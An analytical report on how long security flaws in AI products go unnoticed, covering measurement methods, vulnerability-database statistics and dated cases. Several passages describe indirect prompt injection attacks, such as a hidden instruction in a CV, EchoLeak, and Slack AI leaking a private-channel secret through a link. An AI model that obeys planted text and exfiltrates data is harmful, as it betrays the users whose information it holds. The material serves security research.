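# How long security flaws in AI products go unnoticed, and who finds them

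## What counts as a flaw in an AI feature, and how its age is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Software companies have built such models into email clients, office suites, web browsers and programming tools. An AI feature is a function of a product that sends text to a large language model and displays or acts on what the model returns, such as a button that summarises a long email thread. An agent is an AI feature that can use tools to take actions, such as sending email, running code or browsing the web.

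AI products, like all software, ship with security flaws, and some of these go unnoticed long after release. How long they go unnoticed and who finds them matter for pre-deployment assurance, the tests and arguments a vendor offers before release to show that a system is safe enough to use. If such tests routinely missed flaws in earlier products, a clean result deserves less trust. But any figure for how long flaws go unnoticed depends on what counts as a flaw and the date from which its age is measured, and people who publish such figures disagree on both.

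### One stream of text

When a user asks an assistant a question, the product assembles a block of text, called the context, and sends it to the model. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on such systems, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the context as a triple ⟨s, u, d⟩. The system prompt s holds the developer's standing instructions, u is the user's message, and d is everything the product has fetched, such as documents, web pages, emails and the output of tools. The model returns text. If the text has the form of a tool call, the product runs the tool, adds the result to d and calls the model again. Otherwise, the product shows the text on the screen.

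Vendors publish hierarchies that rank the parts of a model's input by authority. The developer's prompt outranks the user, and a retrieved web page has no authority at all. Vendors train models to follow this ranking, but nothing inside the model enforces it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application. The model may well comply, because it receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of text and only predicts what comes next.

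The candidate's trick is a prompt injection: text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as an email, a web page or this CV, and direct when the attacker types it in as the user. The name dates from 2022 and recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C thinks the comparison is harmful. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which stop the database from running the typed text as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to ignore instructions inside them, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that attackers can still trick models trained this way.

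*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that attacks cannot be perfectly prevented in models that turn instructions and data into vectors in the same space, unless the architecture enforces a separation. This rules out a perfect defence inside current models. The proof does not give the rate at which attacks succeed, and a vendor can still limit what a misdirected model can do.

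So the damage depends on the product around the model. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and an exfiltration channel, which is any route by which data the model can read reaches an attacker. For example, the product may automatically load an image from an address that contains the stolen data. Microsoft 365 Copilot met all three conditions, and EchoLeak, a zero-click attack on it (one that needs no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the product), suggests that the problem is real.

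### Bugs, bad connections and weak models

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Reports about AI products use the word for three different things.

One kind of flaw in an AI product is an ordinary software bug that doesn't depend on the model's output. In Transformers, a widely used library for language models, loading a crafted model file could run an attacker's code before the model had produced a word. Security researchers had studied that kind of bug extensively before language models existed. A second kind is a flaw in how the model is connected to data and tools. Langroid, a framework for building agents, evaluated expressions that the model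 had written, so anyone who could steer the model could potentially run commands on the machine. A third kind is a weakness of the model itself, which is its tendency to follow planted instructions or to produce material that its makers trained it to refuse. Getting the model to produce refused material is called a jailbreak. It attacks the model's own safety training, while prompt injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user.

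Both software examples come from *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026), which collected 2,888 vulnerabilities from public databases. They affected 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. Five researchers labelled each vulnerability by hand and judged that 2,772 had nothing to do with language models. Another 75 were in software built around language models but could be exploited without using the model. In the remaining 41, or 1.4%, the attack had to pass through a model. In 20 of those 41, the software ran code or an expression that the model had generated. The others involved database queries, tool actions, and the display or parsing of the model's output.

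The count of 41 is low because the reviewers left out doubtful cases, and it covers only open-source components. Even so, most "AI vulnerabilities" counted by product name are ordinary bugs, so their average age mostly reflects the age of ordinary bugs.

The three also differ in what a repair achieves. A programmer can permanently patch the file-loading bug. The vendor of a badly connected product can close the connection, for instance by refusing to load images from outside addresses. The model's weakness remains after both repairs, and an attacker can try it again through another gap. It therefore helps to distinguish an attack class, which is a general way of attacking that recurs across products, from a single flaw in one product. A variant is a new flaw open to the same attack class as one already fixed.

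When a fix was incomplete, the CVE Program lets the organisation that assigns the number decide whether a variant counts as a new flaw, with its own start date, or as part of the old one. The program also advises against treating the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detector as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific hole. A researcher who only gets text past an injection filter may therefore have found nothing that the CVE catalogue would list. If the same text makes the product leak a mailbox, the leak is much more likely to qualify for an entry.

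### From introduction to publication

A flaw passes through five stages: introduction, discovery, report, fix and publication. The introduction date is the day the flawed feature or version became available to users. The discovery date is the day of the first known finding or, if that finding is undated, of the first report to the vendor. The finder may be an outside researcher, a user who comes across the flaw by accident, a team engaged in red teaming (attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its flaws), or an attacker. Attackers have every reason to keep quiet, so the first known finding may not be the first. Rediscovery, in which two or more parties find the same flaw independently, is common enough that the first report may not come from the first finder.

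The latent period is the time from the introduction date to the discovery date, and it depends on how hard people look and how hard the flaw is to see. The report-to-fix time runs from the first report to the vendor until the flaw is closed, and it depends on the vendor. The two can differ greatly. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of flaws that its models have found in open-source projects, which are mostly ordinary software. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 of them and knew of patches for 629. For the other 4,458, the latent period had ended but, as far as Anthropic knew, the report-to-fix time was still running.

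Outsiders learn these dates from a few kinds of public document. A CVE record is a numbered entry in the catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It must name an affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it and link to a public reference. The CVE Program doesn't require the date the flaw was introduced or the date it was discovered. The year in the number is when the flaw became public or when someone reserved the number, so it can't replace either date. An advisory is a notice, usually from the vendor, that describes a flaw and how customers should respond. Some finders also publish a write-up with a timeline, which is often the best source of dates for AI products.

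Coordinated disclosure gives a vendor a fixed time to repair a flaw before anyone publishes its details. Using the publication date in place of the discovery date therefore adds weeks or months to the measured latent period. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. The company reasons that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and says it already sees more rediscovery.

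A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Some companies accept reports without paying. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security in their policies. Where policies did address it, prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time and jailbreaking 27%. Bounty records will therefore undercount weaknesses of the model itself, even widely known ones.

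### Four places to start the clock

In an invented example, on 4 March 2024 a vendor launches an assistant that answers questions about a company's documents. On 9 September 2024 a new version begins to load images from any web address that appears in an answer, which opens an exfiltration channel. Text from outside the company cannot reach the model until 20 January 2025, when the vendor adds a connector to incoming email. On 12 May 2025 a researcher gives the first public talk on this class of attack. Someone else finds the flaw in this product on 16 June 2025 and reports it two days later.

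| The clock starts with | Date | Latent period |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the feature | 4 March 2024 | 469 days |
| Release of the flawed version | 9 September 2024 | 280 days |
| The connector that made the flaw usable | 20 January 2025 | 147 days |
| Public knowledge of the attack class | 12 May 2025 | 35 days |

If the vendor fixes the flaw on 28 July, the report-to-fix time is 40 days in every row, but the latent period varies more than thirteenfold between rows.

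The answer is 280 days under the definition of the introduction date, which is when the flawed version reached users. Outsiders can often find only the launch date, because vendors announce launches but seldom document each later change. Using the launch date can only lengthen the estimate. There is also a good argument for using the connector date, because the CVE Program counts a weakness as a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it, and no outsider could do so before 20 January 2025. A new model can also make a weakness exploitable, just as a new connector can. If the old model could not read text inside pictures and its replacement can, any picture the assistant opens could now carry instructions, even if no other line of the product's code has changed.

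Measuring from when the attack class was first described gives the shortest period in this example, and it is the fairest to the people who were looking, because nobody could have checked for a method that nobody had described. The catalogue's rules similarly allow changes over time to count as new vulnerabilities, and one of their examples is a cryptographic algorithm that became insecure as computers got faster. But it is hard to decide how broad the class should be. Prompt injection has had a name since 2022, so for a feature launched in 2025, using the broad class would mean counting from three years before the product existed. The result would be how long the vendor had had a warning, which is worth knowing, rather than the age of a flaw.

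### Why young products look quick

Right truncation is a bias that makes latent periods in young products look short, because only flaws already found can be counted. A product launched six months ago cannot show a latent period of a year, because any flaw that will take a year to find is not yet in the data.

Suppose a product launches with ten flaws, and people will find them 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 11, 14, 18, 24 and 36 months later. The true average latent period is 12.3 months. An observer who collects the reports six months after launch sees four flaws, with an average of 3 months. At two years the observer sees nine, and the average has risen to 9.7 months even though finders have not become slower. If T is a flaw's latent period and A is the time since its introduction, the records contain only flaws with T ≤ A, so the average for a product of age A cannot exceed A.

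Most AI features are young, so this bias affects nearly every figure about them and makes direct comparison with decades-old software nearly meaningless. Comparing equal periods, such as the flaws people found in each product's first six months, partly corrects for the bias but doesn't show how many flaws remain undiscovered.

### Flaws that leave no record

Many AI features run on the vendor's servers. When the vendor fixes a flaw in one, every customer gets the fix at once without installing anything. Researchers also lose access to the old version, so they cannot test when the flaw first appeared, as they can with a downloadable program.

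For years, few flaws in cloud services could get a record in the CVE catalogue. A 2019 rule allowed one if customers or peers had to act to resolve the flaw, according to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022). Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledged that cloud providers otherwise did not disclose flaws, and promised records for critical ones even when customers need do nothing. Google Cloud has made a similar promise, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. AI products now have such records too. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, whose stated purpose is transparency, covers an information leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the company had already fixed.

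The current rules go further than these promises. They recommend public disclosure and a number for any vulnerability that could cause significant harm, or that requires other parties to act or assess their risk. They also forbid vendors to decide solely on the ground that the technology is cloud or AI. Practice is looser, and OpenAI (2025), for example, generally reserves no number for server-side issues. Its policy also excludes flaws discovered through its standard internal security processes. It is hard to say which way the missing records bias the estimates. Counting flaws that a vendor found and closed within days of launch would lower the average latent period, and counting flaws that it found after two years would raise it.

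Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* is the finder's own account of a flaw in Copilot. On 4 July 2025, Korman was testing the customer audit log, which records who opened what, for a product he was working on at the security-training company Pistachio. He noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving an entry in the log. He had not been looking for a flaw, and he reported it at once. The behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August, 44 days after the report. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below critical, assigned no CVE number and told him it had no plans to inform customers.

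Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had already shown the same gap at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, as Korman then learned and heise online's *AI assistant* also reports. This moves the discovery date back by almost a year. If Bargury's disclosure counts as the first report, the time from report to fix grows from 44 days to about twelve months. Neither account says when the logging first failed, so the latent period remains unknown.

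## Lifetimes measured in code and advisory databases

Most of the flaws that databases list under AI products are ordinary bugs, and researchers have spent two decades studying how long such bugs last. In the software they studied, flaws that were eventually found had usually existed for two to five years. This is a useful but rough baseline, because the studies use different start and end points and can count only flaws that somebody found.

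### From the repair back to the faulty line

Programmers seldom know when they introduced a flaw. But if the source code is public, its history usually is too. That history is a series of commits, which are dated records of the lines programmers added and removed. The SZZ algorithm, named after its inventors' initials, uses these records to work backwards from a repair and look for the commit that introduced the flaw.

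Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues (2019), in *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?*, applied the algorithm to Android, Google's operating system for phones. For each flaw, they identified the lines of code that the repairing commit had deleted or changed, then looked up when each line was first added. The lines often dated from different days, so they calculated a maximum lifetime from the oldest line and a minimum from the newest. For example, if Google publishes a patch in October 2017 that removes lines written in March 2014, June 2015 and January 2017, the flaw is between 9 and 43 months old.

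Google's security bulletins from August 2015 to January 2019 yielded 2,470 patched flaws, and the method could date 549 of them. Their minimum lifetimes averaged 883 days (2.4 years) and their maximum lifetimes averaged 1,350 days (3.7 years). Severe flaws were not found measurably sooner than mild ones.

The analysis excluded the other 1,921 flaws because the bulletin gave no usable link to the repair or because the repair only added lines. SZZ works by tracing deleted lines, so it can't date a flaw when the repair deletes none. This is a serious gap, since the natural way to fix a missing safety check is to add one. SZZ also treats every deleted line as a possible source of the flaw. If a programmer tidies up an old comment in the same commit, the flaw looks as old as the comment, and some maximum lifetimes were more than 6,000 days, longer than Android had existed.

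This study measures lifetimes up to the day Google publishes the patch, so they include the time spent on repair and release. For Android's own code, an average of 62 days passed between the last commit of the fix and the bulletin. The latent period, which ends at discovery, must therefore be at least 62 days shorter on average than the published lifetimes for that code.

SZZ would be unreliable for many AI features even if vendors made their code public. When a new connector makes harmless old code exploitable and the vendor fixes the flaw by editing that code, the algorithm returns the date the old code was written instead of the date the connector was added.

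### Dating from version numbers

Larger studies use advisories instead of code. An advisory normally gives the range of affected releases, and researchers treat the date of the earliest one as the date the flaw was introduced. GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) used this approach for open-source packages that other programmers build into their own software. A flaw typically went undetected for 218 weeks, a little over four years, before it was disclosed. Maintainers then took 4.4 weeks to release a fix.

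GitHub's analysts warned in a footnote that their method "likely skews long". The person who writes an advisory knows which release contains the fix, but testing every older release takes effort and helps few users, since they need to upgrade anyway. The writer therefore lists every version before the fix as affected. A researcher who takes this literally dates the flaw from the package's first release, even if a programmer introduced it much later, and so measures the age of the package rather than the lifetime of the flaw. GitHub's own comparison may show this effect. The time from introduction to fix was typically seven years for Ruby packages and five for JavaScript packages, and the Ruby collection is older.

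Version ranges can also err in the other direction, making an old flaw look new. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) studied libraries that encrypt internet traffic and checked several hundred entries by hand. Many named a single affected version, almost always because someone had recorded only the version current when the flaw was found. The researchers discarded these entries and avoided software whose records habitually listed every earlier version. Of the eight cryptographic libraries they examined, only OpenSSL and GnuTLS had records good enough to use directly, and they estimated the versions for Mozilla NSS by hand. The median lifetime was 4.18 years.

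*The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a median lifetime of 34 days, but this isn't comparable with the figures above. The study counts from when a flaw first becomes publicly visible, through its CVE record or a commit that mentions its CVE number. It also includes only flaws that a project fixed within a year of publication.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
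|---|---|---|---|
| Farhang and colleagues, Android | Programmers write the lines that the repair later removes | Google publishes the patch | Mean of 2.4 to 3.7 years |
| GitHub, open-source packages | First affected release | Disclosure | Typically 4.2 years |
| Blessing and colleagues, cryptographic libraries | First affected release | Release of the patched version | Median of 4.2 years |
| Przymus and colleagues, open-source projects | First public mention | Last commit that mentions the flaw | Median of 34 days |

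GitHub's figure matches that of Blessing and colleagues partly by luck. GitHub's would fall if someone traced each flaw to its real origin, while Blessing and colleagues had already removed the worst entries. Still, two to four years is a fair estimate from the table for well-known open-source code. Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) likewise found that flaws in free and open-source software can survive for years before anyone fixes them.

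### Flaws that somebody already knew about

All these studies date discovery from a public report or fix, but some flaws are found long before that by someone who keeps them private. Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined a set of these privately held flaws for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites RAND's estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. GitHub cites RAND's figure of five years for how long such flaws typically go undetected.

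If secret flaws came to light only through rediscovery, at RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, about three quarters would still be secret after five years, and half would still be secret after nearly twelve. So if both RAND figures are right, many secret flaws must end in some other way, for instance because the vendor rewrites the code or someone notices an attack. The years in which a flaw is held in secret fall outside the latent period, which ended when the holder found the flaw.

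Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), also cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that attacks using flaws unknown to the public went on for 312 days on average before disclosure. Lifetime estimates that treat the public report as the date of discovery therefore include an unknown number of flaws that attackers found first.

The 5.7% figure is also nine years old and dates from a time when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person weeks or months, so it may well be too low now. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, within six weeks of one another, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, now ask people to treat any bug they found with a language model as already public. These examples are not measured rates, but they are consistent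 with Anthropic's remark that it sees more rediscovery than before.

### Does searching use up the supply?

When flaws are sparse, each repair removes a noticeable share of what attackers could use, and new reports should eventually become rare. This doesn't happen if flaws are so plentiful that the next searcher finds a different one. The security writer Bruce Schneier described these two possibilities in 2014, but the dispute is older. Rescorla (2005) found no clear sign that flaws were being depleted in mature software. Ozment and Schechter (2006) did find a decline in reported flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had audited the code for years. Flaws in OpenBSD had survived for more than two years on average before someone found and fixed them.

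Both findings can be true. Programmers working on a live product add new flaws while other people remove old ones, so reports can hold steady even as the old code gets cleaner. GitHub ran its code analyser over every commit to several thousand popular projects across five years. A line written in 2020 was just as likely to introduce a potential flaw as a line written in 2016. (The analyser raises alerts, and nobody confirmed that each alert was a real flaw.)

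The number of reports is also hard to interpret because it depends on how many people are looking and on their tools, which changed a great deal in 2026. A decline may mean that the code has improved or that searchers have moved on, and a rise may mean only that searchers have become better at finding flaws.

### The surge of 2026

Lbath and colleagues studied the CVE catalogue as of 31 October 2026, with 304,028 records published since 2018. The catalogue gained 89,749 records between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Records increased for every class of flaw, but six of the organisations that issue them accounted for two thirds of the growth: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, Chrome, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project.

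AI is the obvious explanation, but the evidence that it is the main cause is mostly the timing. By late 2025 agents could find and confirm flaws in real software without human help, and by May 2026 the strongest did so reliably in code that experts had been examining for years. The catalogue offers little direct proof. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as a finder, though this is a lower bound because most records name no tool at all.

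The flaws in the new records are also more severe. Issuers rated 46% of them high or critical in 2025 and 56% from July to October 2026, and the increase remains when the researchers compare the same issuers and types of flaw.

From July to October 2026, monthly reports of severe bugs (rated high or critical) that were at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as common as in 2025. The researchers found this increase in the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with known release dates.

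Most of the ratio comes from a general surge in bug discoveries, which raised the number of old bugs found along with the rest. Among records with a known age, the share of old bugs rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The researchers could date most records for the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3% of the others, so the result covers a small and probably unrepresentative share of the world's software.

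Even so, it undermines the baseline. A bug that was ten years old in the summer of 2026 was already in the code when Farhang and colleagues, GitHub, and Blessing and colleagues counted flaws between 2019 and 2021, but it isn't in their averages because nobody had found it. Right truncation is usually a problem with young products, but it also affects old ones whenever searchers improve. The two-to-four-year figures describe the flaws that people could find with the tools of the time. If many more bugs like these remained undiscovered, the true average for all flaws in that software must have been longer.

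Some practitioners expect the surge to end once people have checked existing code with the new tools, which assumes that flaws are sparse. In the code that Lbath and colleagues could date, there was no sign by October that flaws were running out. But ten months is a short time in which to detect a decline, and the tools kept improving, which would hide its early stages.

#### Who gets the credit

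Records that vendors and projects issue for their own software rose 2.8-fold. Records from third parties, such as research firms and bug bounty programmes, rose 1.6-fold, although they had been growing faster since 2022. Lbath and colleagues conclude that code owners have gained the most from AI so far, since vendors always had access to their own code.

That conclusion may be right, but the organization that issues a record did not necessarily find the flaw. When an outside researcher reports a flaw to Microsoft, Microsoft issues the record. A rise in vendor-issued records could therefore mean that vendors are finding more flaws themselves, that outsiders are reporting many more, or that vendors have changed what they choose to publish.

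Credits, where they exist, are better evidence of who finds flaws. In 2026, 43% of records named a finder. They credited 10,326 distinct finders between January and October, up from 3,987 a year earlier. People or organisations with no earlier credit since 2018 received 70% of the credits, a share that had fallen every year from 2022, to 51% in 2025. Apparently, finding a flaw that deserves a CVE record no longer requires a track record. The 70% figure is probably a little high, because finders are identified only by the name in the credit line, so an experienced researcher who adopts a new handle counts as a newcomer. The credits also don't reliably show how much vendors find themselves, because a company has less reason to thank its own staff in public than an outsider.

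#### Fixing has not kept up, or has it?

The time from report to fix changed little. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to vendors, gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days between 2020 and 2023 and in 36 to 45 days in 2026.

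Both medians are less reassuring than they look because they cover only flaws that the vendor has fixed. A growing backlog of unfixed flaws would not affect them until the vendor started fixing those flaws. The latest quarter of the Zero Day Initiative data has the highest median in the series, 148 days, but that figure is based on only 28 fixed cases from six weeks.

Maintainers fixed between 5 and 26% of the reports that outsiders sent in bulk. Programmes that sent a smaller, curated set had 58 to 94% of their reports fixed. Similarly, in Anthropic's tally of 5,087 reports, maintainers had fixed 25% of the flaws that an outside firm reviewed before Anthropic reported them, and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes differ in their targets and in the severity and age of their reports, so the way reports were sent may not explain the difference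 in fix rates. Low fix rates for bulk reports also predate language models. The Linux community fixed 26% of the reports from syzbot, an older automated tester, within 90 days.

Attackers have not visibly sped up either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Among flaws added within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24 and 30% were on the list by the day of the record, which is another sign that the official discovery date often comes after the actual discovery.

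### The old code under new AI projects

One figure suggests that flaws stay hidden even longer in AI software than in other software. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that half of the flaws in the packages they examined went undisclosed for more than 56.2 months (4.7 years). Alfadel and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a median of 39 months for Python packages in general.

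The researchers started with 52 open-source language models and listed the 482 Python packages that the code in their repositories imports. They then collected 890 known flaws in those packages from Snyk, a commercial database, and measured each flaw's lifetime from the release of the first affected version. As with GitHub's method, this skews the figure long. More importantly, the flaws are in code that the AI projects borrow. Django, a toolkit for building websites, Ansible, which automates the configuration of servers, and TensorFlow account for 632 of the 890. TensorFlow is a machine-learning library, but it is older than today's language models and serves many other purposes. The 56.2-month figure mostly measures how long flaws last in ordinary code beneath AI projects, and it provides almost no information about how long a flaw in an assistant or an agent goes unnoticed.

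The comparison with 39 months is also weak because a large batch of flaws with the same age can pull the median towards that age. Flaws have the same age when they share a package, a first affected release and a disclosure date. TensorFlow accounted for 200 of the 239 flaws disclosed in 2021, and a single TensorFlow release fixed 117 low-severity flaws.

Liu and colleagues calculated their median with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method common in medicine, which seems at first to deal with right truncation. It estimates the probability S(t) that a case survives beyond time t as

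S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), taken over all times tᵢ ≤ t,

where dᵢ is the number of cases that end at time tᵢ and nᵢ is the number still at risk just before it. In a medical trial, patients who are alive when the study closes count in nᵢ for as long as the doctors followed them, and this prevents the estimate from coming out too short. A vulnerability database contains no entry for a flaw that nobody has found. The survivors are missing from nᵢ, and the formula reduces to the share of eventually disclosed flaws that were still undisclosed at time t. A sophisticated method can't restore cases that never entered the data.

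Flaws in third-party packages matter to AI projects. Of the 33 repositories that specified which package versions they needed, 25 allowed at least one version with a known flaw. An attacker who can exploit the web framework an AI product is built on may not need to trick the model. But a vendor can find such flaws by checking its packages against a public database, which is far easier than discovering a new way to misdirect an agent.

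### Advisories for LLM packages

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined AI code more directly in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. They searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms connected with language models and found 295, affecting 133 packages. After reading each package's documentation, they judged that 84 existed mainly to run or coordinate language models. Those 84 packages accounted for 226 of the advisories. They included vLLM, which serves models to users, and LangChain, a framework for building agents.

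The researchers found no new type of coding error specific to language models. The most common types of flaw let an attacker run code or commands, or exploit the way a program rebuilds stored data. When they labelled 100 of the advisories by how an attacker would reach the flaw, 18 involved prompt injection.

That 18% is far higher than the 1.4% that Ma and colleagues found, mainly because Shifat and colleagues sampled almost entirely from packages built around language models and allowed several labels per advisory. The measured share of "AI vulnerabilities" that are about AI therefore depends on which packages are sampled and how advisories are labeled.

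Neither team measured how long the flaws had existed. GitHub's advisories list the affected version ranges but not when the flaws were introduced, and they have no field showing whether a language model is involved. Calculating a latent period for these packages requires looking up the release date of the first affected version, a method that has its own problems.

The table uses ten invented advisories to illustrate the size of the problem. The third column gives the age a researcher would calculate from the record. The fourth gives the flaw's true age at disclosure, which would take an expert hours per flaw to establish.

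| Advisory | Affected versions in the record | Age from the record, in months | True age, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4.0 to 0.6.2 | 5 | 5 |
| B | All before 1.2.0 | 26 | 3 |
| C | 0.9.1 only | 1 | 8 |
| D | All before 0.8.5 | 19 | 19 |
| E | 2.0.0 to 2.3.1 | 9 | 9 |
| F | All before 2.4.0 | 31 | 6 |
| G | 1.1.0 to 1.5.0 | 12 | 12 |
| H | All before 0.3.0 | 7 | 2 |
| I | 3.2.0 only | 1 | 14 |
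| J | All before 1.9.0 | 22 | 11 |

The median age calculated from the records is 10.5 months, with a range of 1 to 31. The true median is 8.5 months, with a range of 2 to 19. The medians are fairly close only because the two kinds of error happen to offset each other. Individual ages are wrong by as much as 25 months.

Partial cleaning makes the estimate worse. If the researcher discards the two single-version entries, as Blessing and colleagues did, but keeps the open-ended ranges, the median rises to 15.5 months. Discarding the open-ended ranges too lowers it to 9 months, close to the true value, but leaves only three of the ten advisories. In a real data set the last column would be blank, so the researcher could not tell which of the three medians to believe.

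The difference between 10.5 months and GitHub's 218 weeks (about 50 months) is also not reliable evidence that people find flaws in LLM packages sooner. The LLM data are right-truncated, since even the package behind advisory F had existed for only 31 months.

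## Dated cases from AI products

Advisory databases contain few useful dates for assistants that run on a vendor's servers. But the people who find flaws in these products often publish their own accounts, which give the day they told the vendor and sometimes the day of the fix. Comparing these dates with the launch dates in product announcements gives a rough estimate of the latent period for individual products. For the 15 cases below with usable start and end dates, the median is 159 days and the range is 1 to 591 days.

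### Estimates that start too late

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this kind for AI features, so the statistics below were calculated for this compilation. The closest published figure is Liu and colleagues' median of 56.2 months, which covers the ordinary packages that AI projects depend on.

Other studies measure only the time after a flaw becomes public, so they leave out how long it went unnoticed. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Maintainers took an average of 37.3 days to fix a flaw after its disclosure. Flaws still unfixed when data collection ended had been public for an average of 92.3 days.

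*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) assembled 24 confirmed flaws in the same kind of software and rated 14 of them critical, but most of the records lacked even an exact publication date. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorts a much larger collection of 7,714 incidents by type of risk. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) measures the gap between the day a vendor reserves a CVE number and the day the record appears. That gap is a lower bound on the time from discovery to disclosure, and again it starts after somebody has found the flaw.

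### Choosing and dating the cases

The table covers 21 well-known flaws. Each was in an AI feature of a named product, or in the way the product connected a model to data and tools. Someone outside the vendor found each flaw, and at least an approximate date is public. The table excludes jailbreaks and bugs that an attacker could exploit without touching the AI feature. A product can appear twice, and a listed flaw may not be the first found in that product.

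Each interval starts on the day the vendor first fully released the feature, or on the day of the public preview if the flaw was found before any full release. Counting from betas would fit the definition of the introduction date more closely, but vendors date betas less reliably. The interval ends on the day the flaw was found or reported to the vendor, or on the day it was published if neither is known. Where only the month is known, the calculation uses the 15th.

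Launch announcements from Slack (2024) and GitLab (2024) give exact launch dates for two of the products. For GitHub Copilot Chat, the table uses 16 June 2024, when Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* (2024) described an earlier flaw in the product. The product is somewhat older, so the latent period in the table is a minimum.

The dates of the reports are generally better documented, because finders like to publish timelines. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* gives the exact day of the report, while the company's *CamoLeak* gives only a month for the flaw in Copilot Chat. Two flaws in Rovo, the assistant built into Atlassian's workplace software, have day-by-day timelines, one in loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* and the other in PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing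 Controls*. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, the security company Zenity Labs and Aurascape each give an exact date for a different flaw in ChatGPT. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) dates the company's discovery of Reprompt, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot, to January 2026. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) gives June as the month of the report for Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI.

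Slack AI is in the table even though Slack rejected the report. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker could post instructions in a public channel that made the assistant put a secret from someone else's private channel in a link. If the victim clicked the link, the attacker received the secret. Slack replied on 19 August 2024 that the evidence was insufficient and that searching public channels was intended behaviour. The point about public channels did not address the leak, which was from a private channel. PromptArmor's account was public by 20 August, when Willison (2024) discussed it in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*.

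An asterisk marks a provisional date, meaning an estimate or a date from general reporting that still needs checking against the vendor's or finder's own document. A latent period has an asterisk if either of its dates does.

| Product and flaw | Introduced | Found or reported | Fixed | Finder | Latent period, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity, Google's coding agent | 18 Nov 2025* | 19 Nov 2025* | Not known | Mindgard | 1* |
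| Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent | 25 June 2025* | 27 June 2025* | 25 July 2025* | Tracebit | 2* |
| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent | 12 Jan 2026* | 14 Jan 2026* | Not known | PromptArmor | 2* |
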